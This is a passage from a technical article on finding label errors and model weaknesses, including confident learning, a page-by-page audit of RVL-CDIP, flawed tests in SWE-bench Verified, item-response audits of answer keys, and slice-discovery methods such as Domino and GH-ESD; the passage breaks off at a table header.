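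The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose each of two models contradicts 5% of the correct labels. If their mistakes are independent, both will contradict only 0.25% of them. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 5%, and the second model adds nothing. Models trained on the same data often share mistakes, and two networks that rely on the background would both classify the horse as an airplane.

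The method also requires a calibrated model. When a calibrated model gives its predictions a probability of 0.8, for example, about 80% of them are right. Engineers can calibrate a trained model by rescaling its outputs so that its confidence matches its accuracy on separate labelled data. For the ImageNet model that Hao and colleagues used, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.26 to 0.03.

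Chibane and colleagues show how poor calibration can make a rare class look mislabelled. They built a small dataset in which one class made up 90% of the examples and the other 10%, with five wrong labels in each. They listed the ten labels to which a model assigned the lowest confidence. Before calibration, all ten belonged to the smaller class, because the model's confidence was low for that class in general. After calibration, the list included examples from both classes. Calibration also improved results on a benchmark of 19 real text and tabular datasets.

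However, calibration also relies on labels. If the separate data contain the same systematic label errors as the training data, the adjusted probabilities will match how often the model agrees with the labels, not how often it is right.

### Checking a label against its neighbours

Neighbours can help an engineer decide whether the model or the label is wrong. For example, suppose a held-out image has the recorded label "0", but the network gives "6" a probability of 0.93 and "0" a probability of 0.05, so the loss is 3.0. The engineer retrieves the ten nearest training images. Nine have the label "6", and they are no farther away than neighbours usually are. The tenth has the label "0", but it also looks like a 6. The engineer then looks at the held-out image and sees a closed loop at the bottom with a stroke rising from it. Its label is almost certainly wrong, and the tenth neighbour's label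 probably is too.

With different neighbours, the same loss of 3.0 would suggest something else:

| What the neighbours look like | Likely cause of the high loss |
|---|---|
| Mostly labelled "6", and the image looks like them | Label error |
| About half "0" and half "6", all similar in shape | Ambiguous input |
| All unusually far away | Atypical example, or input from outside the task |
| Mostly labelled "0", and the image looks like them | Weakness of the model |

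The result in the bottom row is unlikely if the search uses the network's last layer, because neighbours there tend to have the label that the network predicted, even when that prediction is wrong. For the horse against the sky, the search might return only correctly labelled airplanes, and a vote among them would reject the horse's correct label. Embeddings from a separate network are a more independent check, although that network may have its own weaknesses.

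When a network has memorised a wrong label in its training data, it has often moved that image's embedding towards the wrong class. Li and colleagues examined mislabelled training images after forty passes through the training data, and found that the nearest class other than the recorded one was the true class for at most 8% of them. A random guess among the nine other classes would be right 11% of the time. An engineer checking training labels should therefore use embeddings from early in training or from a network that never saw those labels.

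### The confident-learning algorithm

Confident learning is a widely used method for finding label errors from a model's probabilities. It allows for the fact that a model may be more confident about some classes than others. As Hao and colleagues set it out, it works like this:

1. Obtain the model's probability for every class on every example. The model must not have trained on the examples it scores, so training data have to be split and scored in parts, as for held-out losses.
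2. For each class, take all the examples with that label and average the probability the model gives to the class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, list the classes whose probability is above their own threshold.
4. Choose the class on that list with the highest probability. If it differs from the recorded label, flag the label as a likely error.

Suppose the threshold is 0.90 for "0" and 0.60 for "6", because the network generally assigns lower probabilities to sixes. For an image labelled "0", the network gives "6" a probability of 0.70 and "0" a probability of 0.25. Only "6" is above its threshold, so the method flags the label. For an image labelled "6", the network gives "0" a probability of 0.55 and "6" a probability of 0.40. The prediction again disagrees with the label, but neither class reaches its threshold, so the method does not flag it. Both images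 would rank fairly high if sorted by loss, with losses of 1.39 and 0.92.

The method works well when most labels are right and the errors don't form a pattern that the model can learn. Li and colleagues tested it on image sets, including CIFAR images with human and artificial label errors, and trained four more models to get the probabilities. It separated wrong labels from right ones about as well as their own gradient method, which had an average AUC of 0.949 over 22 image settings. However, its flags were less precise than the gradient method's, and it took about 100 times as much computation.

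### What a page-by-page audit found

Larson and Leach got very different results on RVL-CDIP. The dataset's documents come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and its creators never published definitions of the categories. Larson and Leach wrote their own criteria, and seven student volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages against them. The project lead reviewed every label that a volunteer rejected or wasn't sure about.

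They found errors in about 10.5% of the labels. The mislabelled pages fit none of the categories (5.2%), belonged in a different one (3.8%), or fit two or more (1.5%). The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. When reviewers could move a mislabelled "letter" to another category, it was a memo 84% of the time.

Of the 40,000 test pages, 11.8% had a label that was wrong or that the reviewers couldn't settle. Larson and Leach then applied confident learning to the same pages, using eleven models trained on the original labels.

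| | Page-by-page review | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of wrong labels | 11.8% | 2.0–6.0% |
| Share of the wrong labels found | 100% by definition | 10.5–22.8% |
| Share of flagged labels that were wrong | – | 39.7–57.1% |

The method missed more than three-quarters of the errors, and about half of the labels it flagged were correct. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models, had the highest precision but found the fewest errors. Flagging every page where the prediction differed from the label found more errors, but only 23.5% to 38.4% of them.

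The models predicted the recorded label on at least 60% of the pages whose label the review found faulty or left unsettled. Some of those predictions were reasonable, because about a fifth of these pages either fit two categories or were never settled. But even if the models predicted the recorded label on all of that fifth, they must also have reproduced roughly half or more of the plainly wrong labels.

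The label errors followed a pattern, so the models had learned them, just as the model trained on faulty shopping records had. A memo wrongly labelled "letter" can therefore have a low loss and a probability for "letter" above the threshold. Of the test pages labelled "letter", 30.7% were mislabelled, and confident learning found 12.3% of those errors.

The placeholder page is an even clearer case. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements. These predictions matched the labels of 43 pages. The other 11 had various other labels, so a ranking by loss would probably bring them up. An engineer who trusted the models would then relabel them "advertisement", which is just as wrong, as anyone who reads the pages can see. Looking at nearest neighbours wouldn't help either, because they would be other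 placeholder pages, and about three-quarters of those in the collection are labelled "advertisement".

Agreement among the 45 models is weak evidence here because they all learned from the same labels. The best reported model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels, so it must reproduce most of the wrong ones.

The error rate depends on the criteria, which Larson and Leach wrote after the fact. They acknowledge that the line between letters and memos is often unclear, and someone with a broader definition of a letter would count fewer errors. But the placeholder page is not an advertisement under any reasonable definition.

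### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

The same question arises for current language models, where the "label" may be a set of automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems, each taken from a bug report or request in an open-source project. A model sees the report and the code, and writes a change. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers check each problem before including it.

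By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems. The auditors selected 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed any fault they reported. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

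In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One problem called for a tool to read type hints in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional work that wasn't in the description. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three faults. Models often fixed the described fault and still failed. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

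The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, because the auditors chose ones that a model often failed, and flawed tests are one reason for failing. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 if all the others are sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now marks the benchmark as flawed but gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% errors. Either that estimate missed some flaws or the two teams used different standards.

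The engineers found no serious flaw in about 56 of the 138 audited problems. The model most likely failed those because it couldn't reliably do the work.

A model can also solve a flawed problem, and checking only the problems it fails would miss that flaw. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't clearly call for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it, so it had evidently seen this information in training.

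### Questions that stronger models get wrong more often

If many models have answered the same questions, an auditor can look for questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. The answer key may be wrong on these, since stronger models should do better on a sound question.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a score. They used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from the analysis of human exams, describes the chance that a model gives the recorded answer as

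P = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases. The chance of giving the recorded answer is therefore close to *c* for very weak models and close to *d* for very strong ones.

For each question, Land and Bikel fitted the curve twice, once with *d* set to 1, where stronger models match the key more often, and once with *d* set to 0, where they match it less often. The score measures how much better the second curve fits the actual answers, and a positive score means the key is suspect.

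Of the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% had a wrong answer key. Of all 874 items with a positive score, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. One suspect reference answer was that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. The errors came mainly from automatic rules for building the benchmark, mistakes copied from older datasets, and questions with no single best answer.

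These figures are uncertain because another language model, GPT-5.4, made the final judgement on which keys were wrong, drawing on the opinions of several strong models. It may share some mistakes with the 114 models being compared. A positive score can also mean that a question is ambiguous or contains a trap that misleads stronger models.

As on RVL-CDIP, the method can miss wrong labels that models agree with. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, because such items don't help measure differences in ability. Every model agreed with the key on most of the removed items, and the method can't detect any errors in the key among them.

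Skywork-Reward V2, a model that rates answers to help train other models, matched 78% of the answer keys that the method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that Skywork-Reward V2's training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers may have tuned it to them, but they can't tell which from the answers alone.

### What each mistake costs

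Bad labels in the training data can reduce a model's accuracy. When Li and colleagues removed the training examples that their method flagged and retrained, test accuracy rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points across the 22 image settings. Removing the same number of random examples made little difference.

If high-loss examples are correctly labelled but atypical, deleting them removes the only data the model could learn rare cases from. Maini and colleagues found that removing the examples a classifier learned most slowly made it worse, whereas removing those it forgot fastest could make it better. In a medical dataset, deleting high-loss examples could remove patients with an unusual form of a disease from the training data. If the engineer cleans the test data in the same way, those patients disappear from it too, and the measured accuracy rises.

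Dismissing a real weakness as label noise leaves it unfixed, and correcting labels can make this harder to notice. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test images, 940 with correct labels and 60 with wrong ones. It classifies 890 of the 940 correctly. Of the 60 mislabelled images, it predicts the true class for 20 and the same wrong class as the label for 40.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Measured with the original labels | 93% |
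| Measured after correcting only the 20 labels the model contradicted | 95% |
| True accuracy | 91% |

Each of the 20 corrections is right, but together they move the measured accuracy further from its true value, because nobody has checked the 40 wrong labels that match the model's predictions. An engineer can avoid this by also checking a random sample of the examples on which the model and the label agree, preferably without seeing either answer first. Here, a sample of 200 out of the 930 would contain about nine wrong labels, enough to show that the high-loss list misses many of them.

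## How does one get from single errors to a general weakness?

Suppose an engineer has gone through the highest-loss photographs of a network that detects stop signs from a car. The labels are right, the network missed the signs, and several of the photographs show snow. Each one is a real failure, but the engineer wants to know whether the network does badly in snow generally. Getting there takes four steps:

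1. Collect the errors.
2. Look for a group of errors that resemble each other.
3. Describe the group in words, such as "stop signs in snow".
4. Measure the network's accuracy on fresh photographs that match the description, whether or not it gets them right.

Researchers call a group of examples a slice if a person can describe it in words. A company can't do much with a page of similar photographs, but with a description such as "in snow", it can collect more data in snowy regions or delay the launch there. If the description is wrong, the company wastes money, and the extra training may make the network worse on other groups.

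### The performance gap

The claim that a model is weak on a group needs a number behind it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, use

performance gap = average accuracy on all the data − accuracy in the group

Johnson and colleagues count a hypothesis as correct if the network's success rate on the suspected group is more than 20 points below its rate on all images of the same kind of object. For example, if the network finds 90% of all stop signs but only 65% of those in snow, the gap is 25 points, so snow counts as a weakness. They compare only images of the same kind of object because otherwise every group of images of a hard object could look weak.

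The average includes the group itself, which makes the gap smaller for large groups. If *s* is the group's share of the data, then

performance gap = (1 − *s*) × (accuracy outside the group − accuracy in the group)

Suppose half the photographs show snow, and the network is right on 60% of those and 90% of the others. Its accuracy on the snow photographs is then 15 points below its overall average of 75%, but 30 points below its accuracy on the others. For a group that makes up only 2% of the data, these two gaps are almost the same.

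Computing the gap is easy if someone recorded the weather for every photograph. Usually nobody did, and the engineer may not have thought of snow. Slice discovery algorithms search for weak groups without such records.

### Spotlight: a region with high average loss

The simplest of these algorithms looks for a part of the embedding space where the model does badly. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, give each held-out example a weight that depends on its distance from a movable centre **μ**:

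*w*ᵢ = max(1 − τ‖**x**ᵢ − **μ**‖², 0)

Here **x**ᵢ is the example's embedding from the model's last hidden layer, and τ sets how narrow the spotlight is. An example at the centre has a weight of 1, and examples far away have a weight of 0. The algorithm then adjusts **μ** and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible:

maximise Σ *w*ᵢℓᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, subject to Σ *w*ᵢ ≥ *S*

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i*. Without the minimum size *S*, the spotlight could shrink until it covered only the single worst example. d'Eon and colleagues set *S* to 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data, because smaller spotlights had no visible theme and larger ones took in too much. To find another weak region, the algorithm lowers the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

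In a set of Amazon reviews, the highest-loss examples were almost all mislabelled, as often happens when people sort by loss. The first spotlight instead found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it was trained only on English. The spotlight probably passed over the mislabelled reviews because it averages loss over a region, so the low losses of similar, correctly classified reviews offset the high loss of a single mislabelled one.

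For a network that predicts the perceived gender of a face, the spotlights found faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The algorithm had no access to age or race labels. In chest X-rays, however, it found images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, both of which were also easy to see in a plain list of the highest-loss images. Several ImageNet spotlights contained busy scenes with more than one possible label, so a region's high average loss can still come from ambiguous labels.

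### Domino and PlaneSpot: clusters that take account of errors

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, divide the data into clusters instead of searching for one region. Their algorithm has three stages.

In the first, it computes an embedding for each image with CLIP, a separate network that places images and text in the same space, so that a photograph of snow lies near the word "snow". In the second, it fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping clusters. The score of an image for cluster *j* is

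P(*j*) × P(embedding | *j*) × P(label | *j*)^γ × P(prediction | *j*)^γ

The embedding term groups images that look alike, and the other two terms group images with the same label and the same prediction. The exponent γ sets the weight of the label and prediction terms. In the third stage, the algorithm names the cluster by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average embedding of the most common class, and picking the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the difference. Without the subtraction, the name for a cluster of snowy stop signs would probably be "stop sign".

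Johnson and colleagues ran Domino with γ = 10, its default, which separates errors from correct predictions very strongly. Suppose the network misses the sign 90% of the time in one cluster of stop signs in snow and 10% of the time in another. For a photograph where it missed the sign, the prediction term favours the first cluster by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The embedding would have to favour the second cluster by even more to put the photograph there.

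Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a model with a known weak slice. Some slices were rare in training, some had many label errors, and some broke a correlation the model relied on. For example, a model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs may miss a collapsed lung without a drain. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, the top-ranked name it gave a slice was the true name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

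On natural images, embeddings from the model under study did nearly 15 points worse on average than CLIP's. The last hidden layer works well for finding neighbours that explain a single prediction, but a model that never learned to detect snow may not give snowy photographs similar embeddings. The difference was much smaller when the model relied on a correlated feature, presumably because its embeddings then had to represent that feature. For those slices, sorting the images by label and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model.

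PlaneSpot, from Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, does use the model's own embeddings. It reduces them to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a further number, and fits a mixture model. It then ranks the clusters by

error rate × number of errors

A cluster with 8 errors in 10 images scores 6.4, and one with 40 errors in 100 scores 16, so the larger cluster ranks first despite its lower error rate. In experiments with artificial images and models whose weaknesses the researchers knew, PlaneSpot matched or beat earlier methods in many cases. But the researchers compared only how well the methods recovered the groups, and a person still has to work out what each group means.

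### Do people draw the right conclusion from a slice?

Developers of these algorithms had mostly judged a slice by whether they could see what its images had in common. Johnson and colleagues tested whether the conclusions people drew from slices were true. They trained ResNet-18 to detect objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on held-out photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from each algorithm and made four sets of randomly chosen errors as a baseline, for a total of 60 slices.

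The 15 participants were computing students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices and wrote a hypothesis for each, making 180 in total, and each slice was seen by three of them. For each slice, a participant saw 20 photographs with the errors marked, described one group on which the model did badly, selected the photographs that fitted the description, and rated how hard the description was to write. Participants did not know which algorithm, if any, had produced a slice.

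The researchers then looked for photographs that matched descriptions such as "people feeding a giraffe". They used CLIP to rank the giraffe photographs by similarity to the text, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched the description. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of a giraffe". For 44 hypotheses they found fewer than 15 matching photographs, so they could test only 136.

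Of these, 70 (51%) were correct. The proportion correct was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. The difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). The difference between Domino and PlaneSpot narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06), and PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could easily be chance (*p* = 0.38).

The exact percentages depend heavily on how the researchers found the photographs. The model found the broccoli in 88% of CLIP's closest matches for "a photo of broccoli", which were probably clear, unobstructed views, but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in two other ways. First, they compared each group with every photograph of the object. Then they did the same but searched for photographs that fitted the full description better than they fitted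 the object's name alone.

| Slices shown | Main analysis | Compared with all photographs | Different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The order is the same each time, and Domino did significantly better than random errors in all three. This is good evidence that Domino helped these participants, but much weaker evidence that any particular share of its slices leads to true conclusions, because the estimates range from 53% to 89%. The statistical test treated the hypotheses as independent, although three people described each slice. The researchers also searched for matching photographs among those the algorithms had already used, so some of a slice's own errors could have counted in favour of its hypothesis.

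Participants found slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors. On average, their descriptions matched about 13 of the 20 photographs in an algorithm's slice and 9 of the 20 random errors. But for the algorithms' slices, the number of photographs a hypothesis matched had almost no correlation with whether it was correct (0.06). Hypotheses that matched at least 15 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

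The participants also disagreed about what they saw. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices. For one of these, they all wrote that the model failed on broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. A team could test each description as a separate hypothesis, but an engineer working alone sees only one of them.

### Why a convincing slice can be misleading

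An algorithm that looks for errors can make a group seem much worse than it is. Suppose the data include 200 photographs of stop signs in snow. The network is right on 180 of them, or 90%, which is also its average on all stop signs, so the performance gap is zero.

A slice discovery algorithm might nevertheless group the 20 errors into one slice. The slice would look convincing because all 20 photographs fit the description "snow". The network's accuracy on them is 0%, so an engineer who used the slice to judge performance in snow would see a gap of 90 points.

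This probably explains why Johnson's participants learned so little from the number of matching photographs. That number measures how well a description fits the slice, but the gap depends on every photograph that fits the description, including the 180 that the algorithm left out. Johnson and colleagues regard the effect as a natural result of designing algorithms to return groups with many errors.

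Using held-out data doesn't prevent this selection bias. The network never trained on the 20 photographs, but the algorithm chose them because the network got them wrong. They can suggest a hypothesis about snow, but testing it requires photographs chosen without regard to the network's errors.

### Testing a hypothesis on fresh data

The engineer therefore collects 40 new photographs of stop signs in snow, choosing them by the description alone and without looking at the network's outputs. The network is right on 28 of them, or 70%. A sample of 40 is small, so the true accuracy could be quite different. If *p* is the proportion right and *n* the number of photographs, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

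(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 28 out of 40, the interval is about 55% to 82%. It excludes the 90% average, so the network very probably does worse in snow. If the average is accurate, the gap is somewhere between 8 and 35 points, so the test doesn't establish that it is above 20. If the network had been right on 33 of the 40, the interval would have been 68% to 91%, and the engineer still wouldn't know whether there was a gap.

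Very small samples can easily give the wrong answer. Suppose a network detects a kind of object 70% of the time, and we test it on 15 photographs of that object from one group. If the true detection rate for the group is also 70%, there is about a 5% chance that the sample will show a rate more than 20 points lower. If the true rate is 25 points lower, there is about a 35% chance that the sample will show a gap of less than 20 points.

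Testing many hypotheses also raises the chance of a false alarm. When the true accuracy in a group is 90%, a sample of 40 gives a confidence interval entirely below 90% about 4% of the time. An engineer who tests 20 such groups has a better than even chance of at least one false alarm. Retesting each hypothesis that passes, using a second fresh sample, would remove most of these.

The safest way to get the photographs is to take a random sample of new data and have someone mark which ones show snow. If snow appears in 2% of photographs, that person must check about 2,000 to find 40. A text search with CLIP is far quicker, but it may return too many photographs that are unusually easy or hard. When Johnson and colleagues compared two ways of searching for five descriptions, the model was right on 47% of the matching photographs from one search and 30% from the other.

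### Looking for counter-examples

People who have a hypothesis tend to look for more cases that fit it. Johnson and colleagues write that existing tools often encourage this because they retrieve the images most similar to those that suggested the hypothesis. They propose showing people examples that contradict the hypothesis instead. One of their participants had asked for something similar, a way to retrieve other images to check how good the description was.

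For the hypothesis about snow, the useful counter-examples are signs that the network detects in snow and signs that it misses without snow. Suppose the engineer notices that many of the 12 new errors were photographs taken at dusk. They sort the 40 photographs by time of day and collect another 80 without snow:

| | Dusk | Daylight |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 10 right of 20 (50%) | 18 right of 20 (90%) |
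| No snow | 20 right of 40 (50%) | 36 right of 40 (90%) |

The network is just as accurate with snow as without it. It does badly at dusk, and the snow photographs had a low average accuracy only because half of them were taken then. The fresh test correctly showed a gap for snow, but the description identified the wrong feature. Collecting thousands of snowy photographs in daylight would have done little good.

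An engineer who looked only at more errors in snow would have had trouble discovering this, because those errors would all have shown snow too. Counter-examples also take little effort to find. A person can often think of a rival description after seeing five or six successes next to the failures, and can then test both.

### What the newer methods change

Domino's names come from CLIP, which doesn't know how the model reached its prediction. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, instead use models that first predict a set of concepts that people can understand, such as the size of a bird, and then compute the class from those concepts alone. The method works like this:

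1. Take the misclassified validation images. Change each predicted concept in turn and measure how much the predicted class changes. Keep the concepts with the largest effect.
2. Cluster the errors by the model's scores for these concepts, favouring clusters whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted ones.
3. Explain each cluster by the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to it.

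One model added two handwritten digits, each between 0 and 3. CB-SLICE found a group in which the model misread the right-hand 3 as a 2 and gave a sum of 5 instead of 6. In another group, the model recognised both digits as 1 but still got the sum wrong. These digits were not red, and the model had seen few such pairs because most pairs of ones in the training data were red. The first fault calls for more varied images of the digit 3, and the second calls for more pairs of ones that aren't red.

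Researchers often score these methods by precision at 10. They take the ten images that a method ranks as most typical of a slice and measure the share that belong to a known weak group. On four datasets, with one way of training the models, CB-SLICE scored between 0.83 and 1.00, and Domino between 0.41 and 0.86. Konforti and colleagues think part of the advantage comes from clustering only errors.

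That choice also means the model's accuracy in every slice is zero, however well it does on the group as a whole. For example, one known weak group is land birds photographed on water, and the model classified about 80% of those correctly. So CB-SLICE better explains why the errors happened, but it can't measure how common they are in the group. It also requires training data labelled with concepts and a model built around those concepts.

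Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, put the hypothesis before the group. Their method is for models that locate objects within images, where a photograph may contain nine cars that the model finds and one that it misses. A language model lists situations that are likely to cause trouble, such as "bicycle at night", and a second set of hypotheses comes from descriptions of objects in the dataset. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then judges whether each object fits each hypothesis. Its scores for answering "yes" and "no" give

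match = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as objects match it more closely. It scores objects that the model detected correctly as well as those it missed, which avoids much of the selection effect. It accepted the hypothesis about dumpsters that look like trucks, rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and had too few examples to decide on "cars occluded severely by trees".

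To test the method, three computer vision researchers defined groups of errors that several detectors made on more than 12,000 photographs, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking which objects belonged to each group. GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. A language model matched 74% of GH-ESD's 102 slices to one of the experts' groups and judged that the slices covered 90% of those groups. The earlier method produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% corresponded to one of the experts' groups.

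Real data would be harder than the benchmark, because the researchers replaced the detectors' outputs with correct answers for every object outside the experts' groups. This removed the scattered errors that could be mistaken for a pattern. A single chance error can also make a hypothesis pass the trend test, which sorts the objects by match, fits a line within a sliding window of as few as five objects, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. For example, if five objects have matches from 0.90 to 0.94 in equal steps and the model fails only on the last, the slope is 20. A variant that uses rank correlation and requires statistical significance did about equally well on the benchmark and seems safer.

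In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) involve a person in the search. They begin with an error by GPT-5, which answered that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it associates cold cities with the north. A program could look for a similar question, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, which GPT-5 also got wrong. A person then confirms that the two errors belong together, and the program uses that person's answer to choose its next question.

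The researchers used online comments that people had already sorted into groups, and trained a small classifier on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B to recognise members of a group. Asking for labels on the comments the classifier was least certain about worked best. For comments marked "disagree", the classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with labels for 2% of the comments (250 of 12,504). Groups based on identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. A simpler classifier hardly improved at recognising "disagree" and "sad" comments with fewer than 1,000 labels.

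This makes it easier to find members of a group once someone has a group in mind, but it doesn't test whether the language model does worse on them. Two wrong answers about cold cities fit the idea about climate, but they could also be unrelated mistakes in geography. A proper test would involve writing 50 pairs in which the colder city is further south and 50 in which it is further north, and comparing GPT-5's accuracy on the two sets.

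### Collecting similar data and retraining

An engineer can also try to fix a weakness without describing it. Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Debugging*, took 1,031 photographs that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified, from 160 difficult classes. For each one, they selected the 46 most similar images from a pool of 952,022 Flickr photographs, considering only those that had come up in a search for the same class. They measured similarity using embeddings from DINO, a separate network that was better than standard classifiers at matching both the object and its setting. They then trained a new network on the original data plus these 47,426 images.

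If the original errors were isolated accidents, training on images similar to them shouldn't help much with other errors. Singla and colleagues therefore held 719 errors out of the search. The original classifier got all of these wrong by construction, and the new network got 29.6% of them right.

Similarity accounts for only about nine points of that increase, since a network trained with the same number of randomly chosen images from the same classes got 20.2% right. Any newly trained network will get some of another network's errors right because the two make different mistakes. The network trained with similar images also did better on the errors used for the search (36.3%) than on the separate ones, which suggests that some of what it learned was specific to those photographs.

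The 719 errors came from a test set of 1,668 photographs, of which the original classifier got 949 right. The reported accuracies on the whole set make it possible to work out how many new errors each network made:

| Images added to the training data | Old errors fixed | New errors made | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,426 similar to the errors | 213 | 97 | +116 |
| 47,426 at random | 145 | 113 | +32 |
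| The whole pool | 166 | 217 | −51 |

Adding the whole pool fixed more of the old errors than adding random images did, but it made the network worse overall, probably because many Flickr images don't match their search term. Someone who checked only the old errors would have seen an improvement. The similar images produced more than three times the net gain of the random ones, and accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes hardly changed.

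This is fairly good evidence that many of the errors had something in common that the model could learn from more data. It doesn't show what that was, and the result combines 160 classes, so some may have had a general weakness and others only a few odd photographs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment that began with a description of a weak group. After GH-ESD had identified bicycles partly hidden by a person as such a group, they gave those images more weight in training. Average precision on bicycles, a standard measure of detection accuracy, rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary extra training on bicycle images. The score covers all bicycles, so a separate test on partly hidden ones is still needed to show that detection of those improved, as the hypothesis predicted.

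## Do similar examples help people spot wrong predictions?

A doctor or loan officer who uses a model at work usually has to decide whether to accept a single prediction without knowing the correct answer. Similar cases could help if they led people to doubt wrong predictions and trust right ones. To test this, researchers ask people to judge a mix of right and wrong predictions, with and without seeing similar cases.

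### Accepting, rejecting and trusting

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 predictions. A user accepts 70 of the 80 right predictions and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. They decide 85 cases correctly, compared with 80 if they had accepted every prediction. In the other 15 cases, they either reject good advice (10 cases) or accept a wrong prediction (5 cases), which is over-reliance.

If *p* is the share of predictions that are right, *a* the share of right predictions the user accepts, and *r* the share of wrong ones they reject, then

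share decided correctly = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

In the example, *a* is 0.875 and *r* is 0.75. Suppose similar cases make the user more willing to accept any prediction, raising *a* to 0.975 and lowering *r* to 0.45. The share of correct decisions rises from 85% to 87%. But if half of the predictions were wrong, the same change would lower it from 81% to 71%. Experiments usually include far more errors than a model makes in normal use, because participants would otherwise see too few of them. An explanation can therefore look harmful in an experiment and still raise accuracy in practice, or the other way round.

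The more accurate the model, the harder it is for a person to improve on it. If the model is right 98% of the time, a user who rejects three-quarters of the wrong predictions does better than one who accepts everything only if they reject fewer than about 1.5% of the right ones.

Researchers measure trust as a separate outcome, using questionnaires about the system as a whole. People's reported trust in a system can change independently of how well they make decisions about its predictions.

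### Everyday photographs and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared nearest neighbours with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to the prediction. They recruited 320 people online to judge predictions by ResNet-34, a standard image network. Each person saw a photograph, the predicted label and the model's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some saw only this information, while others also saw a heatmap or the three training images from the predicted class that were nearest to the photograph.

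Half of the participants judged photographs from ImageNet, which mostly show familiar things, and half judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. A third of the predictions were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes the researchers had caused by slightly altering the image.

On ImageNet, people who saw nearest neighbours judged 76.1% of cases correctly, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the model's confidence and between 72.1% and 73.9% for people who saw heatmaps. On dogs, neighbours lowered the figure from 61.7% to 57.2%. The table shows the results for the unaltered photographs. GradCAM is a widely used kind of heatmap.

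| | ImageNet: right accepted | ImageNet: wrong rejected | Dogs: right accepted | Dogs: wrong rejected |
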